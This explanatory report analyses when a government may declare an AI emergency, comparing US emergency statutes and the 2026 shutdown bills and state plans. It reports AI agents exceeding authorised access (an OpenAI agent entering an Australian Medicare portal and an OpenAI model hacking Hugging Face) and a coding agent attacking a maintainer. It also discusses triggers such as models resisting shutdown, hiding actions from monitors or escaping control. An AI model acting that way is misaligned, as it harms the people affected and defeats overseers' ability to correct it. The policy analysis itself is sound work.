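# Criteria for Declaring a National AI Emergency

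## What does declaring a national emergency do, and has one been declared over AI?

A national emergency declaration gives a government access to powers it does not ordinarily have. In the United States, the president declares the emergency, and the powers come from laws Congress has already passed. During 2026, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems grew more capable and at least one entered a government's computers without permission, American politicians began to argue over whether AI justified declaring a national emergency.

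On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and asked Congress for immediate action. His words changed no law. Only the president can make the formal declaration, as Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out. No vote followed the speech. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, had sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and he plans to bring it back when the new Congress meets in January. The sub-headline of The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* has him calling on President Trump to act, but the passages quoted beneath it ask Congress. (The "Mr. President" of the speech is how senators address whoever is presiding over the chamber.)

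Sanders gave several kinds of grounds for his claim, which would carry different weight in a legal finding. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he spoke of lost jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democratic institutions and the possibility of AI escaping human control. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds that he cited polls in which 81% of Americans say Congress does too little to regulate AI, and an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Polls measure public worry, and Hinton's figure is one expert's judgement. The speech also listed events that an official could investigate and confirm: disruptions to air travel, banking and email, a multi-day outage of a classified system at the National Security Agency,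 and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain. The link to AI varies among these events, and Common Dreams reports no finding that AI caused the outages.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the speech invoked no legal power but could still do harm. If AI were later used for a widespread cyberattack or another malicious purpose, people might not take the alarm seriously because they had heard it before. Cato compared Sanders's warning to earlier fears, including those about the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 public release of GPT-2, a language model that now looks basic. It also argued that a system of government approval would block good uses of AI along with bad ones.

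Y2K is a weaker precedent than it looks. Companies and governments spent years repairing software before January 2000, so the lack of widespread failures afterward does not show that the danger was imaginary. Cato accepts that a real AI emergency could arise, and says the time to discuss responses and limits on government power is before it does. It therefore disagrees with Sanders about the threshold for an emergency. Press accounts of his speech do not mention any event or measurement that turned AI from a worrying technology into an emergency, or any that would show the emergency was over.

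### What a declaration does under US law

Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) to end emergencies that earlier presidents had left in force and to set a procedure for new ones. To declare an emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He cannot use any emergency power until he specifies, in the proclamation or an executive order, the provisions of law under which he or his officials will act. Agencies must then keep an index of the rules they issue under the emergency, and the president must report its costs to Congress. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

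Declaring a national emergency lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. It does not give the president any power that those statutes don't contain.

The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency", list qualifying events or require any level of evidence, so the judgement belongs to the president. Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes that courts can review disputes over the legality of emergency powers and that Congress can also restrain the president. But the Act gives judges no test for whether an emergency exists. Courts have more specific text to apply when they review the president's actions under the statute he names as the source of his powers, because that statute sets out what he may do and to whom.

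Three such statutes come up most often in discussions of AI.

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) requires a declaration under the National Emergencies Act, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president could then block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, such as foreign investment in a developer or the sale of its services overseas, but the statute offers no clear basis for stopping an American company from training a model at home for American customers.
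- The Defense Production Act of 1950 needs no national emergency declaration for its main powers. The government can make companies put defence contracts first, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry, which could mean claiming a developer's computing capacity or demanding reports on its models. Congress wrote it to get things made, and an order to stop making something would stretch it. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it.
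- The Stafford Act of 1988 has its own declarations, of an "emergency" or a "major disaster", usually at a state governor's request. They release federal money, staff and supplies. If an AI-assisted attack cut off a state's electricity, the Act could help pay for generators and shelters, but it would give the president no authority over the company whose model the attackers used.

None of the three clearly lets a president halt a domestic training run, with or without a declaration. The pause Sanders wants would probably need a new law, so it made sense for him to appeal to Congress, even though the phrase "national emergency" suggests action by the president.

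### Declarations, determinations and orders

In public debate, people tend to treat three separate legal acts as one. The broadest is the general declaration just described, which covers a situation and does not by itself require any company to do anything.

A determination is narrower than an emergency declaration. It is an official's formal finding that the conditions a particular law sets for using a power are met. Before using the Defense Production Act to control how a material reaches the civilian market, for example, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He can make that finding without a national emergency in force. IEEPA requires the president both to declare a national emergency and to identify an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat.

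An order aimed at one company or model affects a developer directly. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security risks, told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to temporarily close global access to two new releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите*, a Nippon.com interview, the Japanese politician Masaaki Taira compared the episode with a cutoff of oil. He said that importing countries could hold out for some months if the Strait of Hormuz closed, whereas an American order to switch off Fable 5 would end access at once.

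An order against one model needs evidence about that model, while a general declaration needs evidence that ordinary law can no longer handle a whole situation. A declaration can also expose many companies to new powers, including some that have done nothing dangerous. Saying that a test result or a cyberattack "should trigger an AI emergency" is therefore too vague, because the same result might be more than enough to justify an order but fall far short of justifying a declaration.

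### Incidents, emergencies and crises

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Developers increasingly run frontier models as agents that can browse the web, write and run code, and carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step.

UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026), which relies largely on statements by the Australian government, reports that an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exceeded its authorised access during a research task in June 2026. The agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September. A government investigation found that no patient's confidential data had leaked. According to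 Hindustan Times' report of his speech, Sanders described an agent that "hacked into the country's healthcare system", which suggests something larger than a statistics portal.

No statute defines "incident," "emergency" or "crisis" for AI, and people use the words loosely, but the Australian case helps to draw a workable distinction. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or could have, and which the operator and ordinary authorities can handle. Australia took the portal offline, moved the data somewhere safer, investigated, and published 18 recommendations in November, all without special powers. An emergency calls for faster or stronger action than ordinary powers allow. A crisis is a broader term for a period of serious disruption in which leaders must make large decisions under pressure, and it need not be a legal matter. The loss of millions of jobs over several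 years could be a crisis, but Congress would have time to respond with ordinary legislation. A model copying itself across power companies' networks could be an emergency within hours, before the public noticed anything wrong.

The portal breach was also capability evidence, meaning test results or observed behaviour that show what an AI system can do, whether or not it has done harm. The agent showed that it could get into a government system without permission. It is less certain that this was a loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator intended, in a way they cannot readily stop. The agent's conduct fits the first half of that definition, but UA.News does not report that OpenAI tried and failed to stop it. A criterion that left out the second half would also cover many software faults.

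### Has any government declared one?

As of early December 2026, no government was known to have formally declared an emergency over AI itself, though a declaration by an American state or a small country might have drawn little notice. The closest American precedent is President Biden's 2023 declaration over investment in Chinese technology, which covered AI as one field among several.

Japan came closest in 2026. On 9 October Taira, who heads the cybersecurity body of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, said that the country was in "a state of emergency in cyber space". Attacks had disrupted more than 20 companies, and the security firm Macnica had counted 119 attacks on Japan in the year to 6 October, compared with 86 in the whole of 2025. Taira's statement could not put Japan under emergency law because he was speaking as a party official. Some headlines still presented it as a government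 declaration, including Pritchard's *Japan declares a national cyber emergency* (2026) and *Japonia declară „stare de urgență în spațiul cibernetic”* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But IT Pro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026), which gives a fuller account, reports that the party was asking the government to set up a task force and had not yet formally submitted its plan to the prime minister's office.

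AI's role in the attacks was also unclear. Adevărul, relaying the Financial Times, reported that no one had yet established a direct link between AI and the wave, but IT Pro cites an investigation by Japan's computer emergency response team that found attackers had used AI tools to scan for known weaknesses. Both reports could be true if AI sped up some of the attacks but did not cause the surge. In November the Japanese government announced what ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) calls an emergency package, with AI and cyber rescue teams. "Emergency" there seems to describe the urgency of the measures, not a legal status.

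The White House had taken two formal steps by then, neither of them an emergency measure. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the order places no obligations on private companies and that for now the new term means the same as the old one. The change could confuse anyone drafting an emergency law, because "Super Intelligence" in federal usage now covers all AI, while the "superintelligence" that Sanders wants to ban does not yet exist. The president also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, and its reported charter includes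 considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. At present, officials may learn of an event like the Australian one only if the company chooses to tell them.

### What a criterion must settle

Any rule for declaring an AI emergency has to answer four questions, and the National Emergencies Act answers only some of them.

- The trigger is the event or evidence that permits or requires the measure. It might be deaths, damage to a power grid, a model's escape from its developer's control, or a test result that shows a dangerous ability before anyone has come to harm. The Act leaves this open.
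- The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. In Japan in October, "attackers used AI tools" had evidence behind it and "AI caused the wave" did not, and a rule would have to state which of the two was enough. The Act sets no standard.
- The certifier is the person or body with legal authority to decide that the trigger has been met. Under the Act that is the president alone, who need not consult a technical agency or hear from the developer first.
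- The end is the date, finding or vote that returns the powers. The Act has rules for this, but they run on the calendar and on political decisions. None of them requires anyone to show that the AI system in question has become safe.

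## What would the proposed laws count as an AI emergency?

The American proposals of 2026 would let someone in government order a company to restrict or shut down a particular AI model, a power that federal law does not clearly provide today. None of them would declare a national emergency or depend on one. Instead, an official would make a determination and issue an order, and the proposals differ on what the official must find first. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a listed kind of incident must already have happened. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill and California's plan would let the government act on a serious enough risk. Bernie Sanders's bill would base its pause on how much computing power a developer uses, without requiring an incident or a finding of risk.

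None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would make large AI companies keep a working way to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

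The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds.

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down. The bill does not specify who must do the interfering, so a human saboteur might count as well as the model.
- Conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
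- Concealment by a model of a capability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to the model's own weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work.

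Only the second kind requires harm. The other three are pre-harm triggers, which an event can meet before anyone is injured or anything is damaged. The fourth, loss of control, is also very broad. The term usually implies that people cannot readily stop the system, but the bill does not require this. An AI office assistant that pursues the wrong goal and stops as soon as someone tells it to would fit the wording. The bill limits the power in such a case by requiring any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

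The bill does mention "credible risk" in its instructions for the rules on what shutdown equipment companies must maintain. When writing those rules, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of responses for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to switching it off. This passage affects what companies must be able to do, but it doesn't authorize the Secretary to order them to do it before an incident.

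Supporters have described a broader power than the July text would grant. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes authority over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". It also quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who believes the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the July text, the government would have to wait until one of the four incidents occurred.

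Incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. The exclusion keeps a company from facing a shutdown order because its own tests found a flaw. It is unclear whether the exclusion would still apply when a model escapes its testing environment, as an OpenAI model did when it hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu's office cites that incident as a reason for the bill.

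The bill applies only to large commercial companies. A company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would not be covered, at least until the Secretary changed the definitions, which he must update every year.

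An order could require a company to cut off some users, stop the model from running or shut it down entirely. The listed actions do not include halting the training of a new model, but the list is not exhaustive. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. He would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

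The bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred and later reports this to Congress, but he does not have to publish his evidence or show it to the company. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to him, which is slow for an emergency power.

### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, deals with safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Its eighth section creates an emergency power that is more detailed than the Kill Switch Act's and has a different trigger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

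The bill builds that phrase up in layers. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must bring it about in one of these ways:

- by giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
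- by evading the control of its developer or user.

There must also be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on the model will materially contribute to such harm. The bill doesn't say how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as "material". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm itself need not be close. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon could meet this definition today even if any attack were a year away. A judge might still read "imminent" in its ordinary sense, but the definition gives the Secretary a lot of discretion.

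The Secretary could act in two stages, starting with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination". Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, he must hand over the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

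To go further, he must issue a final order with a written finding that states the factual basis and his main reasons. If his department has published methods for judging this kind of risk, he must apply them and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must also list the conditions for lifting it. He must consult a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but can overrule the official's advice.

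Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a developer might spend more than six weeks under an order that no court had examined. A federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential test, judges ask whether the official reasoned properly from the evidence rather than decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous.

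The power covers more activities than the Kill Switch Act's. It extends to development and to a company's internal use of a model it has never released. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The power applies to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, the power would not apply.

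If a loss of control caused no injuries, the developer would only have to report it within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that companies would have to report every escape, but the emergency power would apply only at 50 casualties or $1 billion. It also warns that a fall in reports could mean that models have stopped trying to escape or that they now try only when nobody is watching, and a government waiting for reports would not be able to tell which.

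The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who declared an emergency under IEEPA could therefore not use that law to stop a model on this ground. The clause looks like a response to improvised action. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. An order based mainly on another ground, such as foreign espionage, might still be possible.

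### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act

Anthropic, whose models were the subject of that June order, has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarised it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

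The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is therefore when a judge gets involved. Under Obernolte's bill, the government stops the model and a judge may review the decision weeks later. Under Anthropic's proposal, a judge decides before the government can stop the model, which protects a company from a mistaken shutdown but delays the response if the danger is real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this choice. Baker Botts does not report how strong Commerce's evidence would have to be, which would matter a great deal in court.

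Baker Botts observes that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident involving $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A past situation could still have met the test, because the test concerns what a model might soon do.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from state law. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic borrowed language from California, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also largely followed the state definitions. California used the figures to define which risks developers must plan for, but Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would use them to decide when the government may stop a model, which is much more consequential. Because the two proposals share this source, their agreement is not independent evidence that 50 people is the right threshold for stopping a model.

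A fourth federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is less developed. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" suggests a narrower test than the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent", but the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's wording, which will determine how narrow the power is.

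### California's plan

California's government wants its own shutdown power. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the work in September. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to build in a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it on 18 November.

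According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, state officials could order a halt if there is evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft treat loss of control as one route to mass casualties or enormous damage, but under California's plan it could apparently justify an order by itself.

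An order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, so they could not shut a model down for everyone if blocking one function would be enough. They would also have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

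Press accounts differ on the standard of proof and on whether a company must first have refused to act, and a bill would have to settle both. UA.News gives the standard as "compelling evidence", while MENAFN gives it as "credible". Credible evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could believe, while compelling evidence has to be strong enough to overcome serious doubt. In the first hours of an incident, officials may have only credible evidence. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the power applies when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. UA.News mentions no such condition. If refusal is required, the power covers only uncooperative companies, and a developer that is trying and failing to regain control might not be subject to it.

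The report also recommends cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to show that they can shut down their models. Separately, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The cap is meant to apply whether or not there is an emergency.

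All of this is advice to the legislature, whose members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot measure is another route. It would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm", according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

Federal legislation might block part of the plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, which would probably rule out California's 48-hour deadline. A state shutdown power might survive, because it does not clearly fit any of those categories and the bill's exclusive procedure binds only federal officials. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, by contrast, say their proposal sets minimum requirements that states could add to.

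### A pause that needs no event

Sanders's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause development above a set level of computing power, regardless of what a model had done or what tests had found. It sets no threshold for an emergency. Congress would judge the risk once, by passing the law, and officials would then only need to measure computing power, which is much easier than estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

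Because of this simplicity, the pause would stop a large training run even if it was safe, but would not apply to a dangerous model built with less computing power. It would also give officials no new powers to act against a model already in service that started attacking hospitals.

### What state law already requires

California and New York have both passed laws about dangerous frontier models, and both laws focus on disclosure. California's *SB 53*, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The codified text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's attorney general can seek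 civil penalties from companies that do not comply, but the law does not let the state shut down a model.

Its threshold for reporting is high. CalMatters describes it as covering only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The statute also covers one other case, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even so, a model could break out of its developer's systems and enter another company's network, and nobody would have to report it, provided nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this list but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control.

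New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The act too gives the state no shutdown power. Illinois has a similar law.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Permitted measures | Review | Status, early December 2026 |
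|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside testing | None set | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Petition within 48 hours, reply within 5 days; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | House bill of July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or over $1 billion in property loss | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Secretary of Commerce | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Hearing on provisional orders; court review after a final order | House bill of July; not law |
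| Anthropic's draft, in Baker Botts' summary | Foreseeable, near-term risk of similar harm from a biological weapon, cyberattack or escape | Not described | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Blocking release or use | A judge rules before any halt | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act, in the announcement from Jacobs's office | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not described | Not described | Stopping dangerous models | "Due process", no details | Outline of 19 November |
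| California report, in press accounts | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | "Compelling" or "credible" evidence; accounts differ | State officials | Least restrictive measure that works, up to shutdown | Court challenge while the order applies | Recommendations only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Computing power above a set level | Measurement | Congress, in advance | Pause on development | No emergency finding to review | In Senate committee |
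| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | None needed for a shutdown, which it does not allow | Developer reports to the state | Reports and civil penalties | No shutdown order to review | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | None needed for a shutdown, which it does not allow | Developer reports to the state | Reports | No shutdown order to review | In force from 1 January 2027 |

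The proposed laws have very different triggers, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer discovers in testing that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The Kill Switch Act would give the government no power over the model, because nothing has happened outside testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict the model immediately if he judged the risk material, and could forbid the company's own staff to use it. Under Anthropic's draft, he would first have to persuade a judge that the risk was near-term, which might be difficult while the model was still unreleased.

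Suppose a model already on sale hides some of its actions from its monitoring software, and no one is harmed. That is immediately a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act only by connecting the concealment to a risk of mass casualties or very large losses. California officials might not need that connection if they could show a serious risk of losing control.

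A third model, used to schedule hospital treatment, makes errors that kill 12 patients, and its developer withdraws it the same day. The deaths meet the Kill Switch Act's threshold and would still meet it a month later, when there might be nothing left to stop. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and California's plan would probably not apply, because the danger has passed and was never likely to reach 50 people.

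## Should a dangerous capability be enough, or must harm come first?

The proposed laws differ mainly in how much has to go wrong before the government may act. The possible evidence can be arranged as a ladder, with a laboratory result at the bottom and a disaster at the top. The example below is a model that might be able to shut down part of an electricity grid. The times are illustrative and would vary a great deal from case to case.

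- A measured ability: in a test, the model breaks into a replica of a grid operator's network. This shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not whether it would do so unprompted or whether anyone would ask it to. If the developer has not released the model, the government may have months.
- A tendency to use the ability: the model attacks the replica when nobody has told it to, or helps most users who request an attack. Researchers call this propensity. It makes harm more likely, but safeguards might still prevent it. There may be weeks left before release, and much less time afterwards.
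- A failure of safeguards: users get around the model's refusals, thieves copy its weights, or the model leaves the environment meant to contain it. A developer might repair a faulty refusal within days, but it cannot call back stolen weights.
- A near miss: the model enters a real operator's network, and an engineer notices and cuts the connection. This proves that the route to harm exists outside the laboratory. The immediate danger has passed, but another model may have the same fault.
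- Actual harm: the power goes out. Nobody doubts the damage, though people may dispute whether AI caused it. Officials can only limit the damage and try to prevent a repeat.

A government might learn of a dangerous capability only after an AI system has used it. Australian officials, for example, did not learn what OpenAI's agent could do until it had entered their Medicare statistics portal.

### The case for acting before harm

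Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that three conditions together justify escalating an incident before anyone has confirmed harm:

- the window for intervention is narrow;
- severe, irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts;
- no single actor can see both the route to harm and the harm itself.

The visibility condition matters because a developer might see its model give someone expert instructions for a nerve agent but be unable to see what that person does next. A hospital treating the victims would see the harm without knowing that a model had helped. If a law requires confirmed harm, neither has enough information to trigger it. SB 53 has this problem because companies need not report the theft of model weights unless harm follows. Gomez and colleagues also see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, because developers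 see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to disclose them. Their example is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report.

They would escalate immediately in three situations: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a dangerous model's weights are stolen and nobody has confirmed that the copies are contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can still correct or shut down its system.

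In each of these events, something has already failed, and none is a test result. Gomez and colleagues accept that testing may reveal such risks before release, but say the question of escalation arises when the risks appear in real use. Their argument therefore supports acting before harm occurs, but not acting on a measured ability alone. In their study, "escalate" means only that the incident needs international coordination. A power to shut down a company's model would need stronger evidence.

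### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Someone using the framework works through eight questions in order.

1. Was AI a cause? If assessors are reasonably confident that it was not, they discard the incident. If they are unsure, they keep it provisionally and look for more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework adds no exclusions of its own but follows those in existing law, such as exclusions for military systems.
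3. Has one of the three situations for immediate escalation occurred?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors judge their combined harm. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a shared pattern of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and does it reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale of severity?
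6. Is the harm spreading across borders in a way that calls for international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was this a near miss that would have been severe, and could the same fault affect other systems? If so, the result is an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help.

Gomez and colleagues applied these questions to ten real incidents, then changed details of each to see what would alter the result. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

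| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm, although Anthropic kept control of the model |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Combined harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Moltbook secured it within hours, but misuse could have been severe |
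| Large numbers of chatbot users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Combined harm across borders, including reported deaths |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | One person harmed, but many agents acting this way could do severe harm |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
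| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military systems out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI had flagged the user and did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign using AI-generated news and video | Escalate | Severe combined harm from linked incidents |
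| A Russian network planted disinformation online for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that developers could not easily undo |

The ricin case came closest to a chemical or biological attack, but it failed on the first question because no public evidence showed that the accused had used AI. He was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. After arrests in Gujarat in November 2025, authorities seized precursor chemicals and found evidence that someone had scouted targets. If investigators had confirmed that a model helped him make ricin, Gomez and colleagues would have escalated the case immediately.

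They ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status, but their own rule for uncertain cases seems to provide one already. It is unclear why they did not use it here. If an emergency law began with the same question, officials could dismiss a real attack because they had not yet traced it to a model.

The results are weak evidence that the framework works. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Two of the five escalations overlap, since the planted disinformation was part of the wider Russian campaign. The scoring is also inconsistent in places. Gomez and colleagues say in one passage that the severity question caught the Grok images, but in the detailed results they score the images at level 3, below the cut-off, and attribute the escalation to their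 spread across borders. Because every incident was already a cause for concern, the exercise cannot show how often the criteria would flag something harmless.

### Harms that existing rules miss

The study is more persuasive about the gaps in current rules. It identifies four patterns that lead the EU's AI Act and SB 53 to miss incidents. The first is that both laws require confirmed harm, even when the developer can see only the danger.

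Judging each incident alone can also understate severity. A single fake image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together could reach 4 or 5. EU rules on computer failures in finance already require firms to add up incidents that share a cause.

Some legal tests are also too hard to apply quickly. One category in the AI Act covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a developer would have to work out which laws those are and what a breach would look like in its data. SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are much easier to apply, but they would exclude a cyber breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people.

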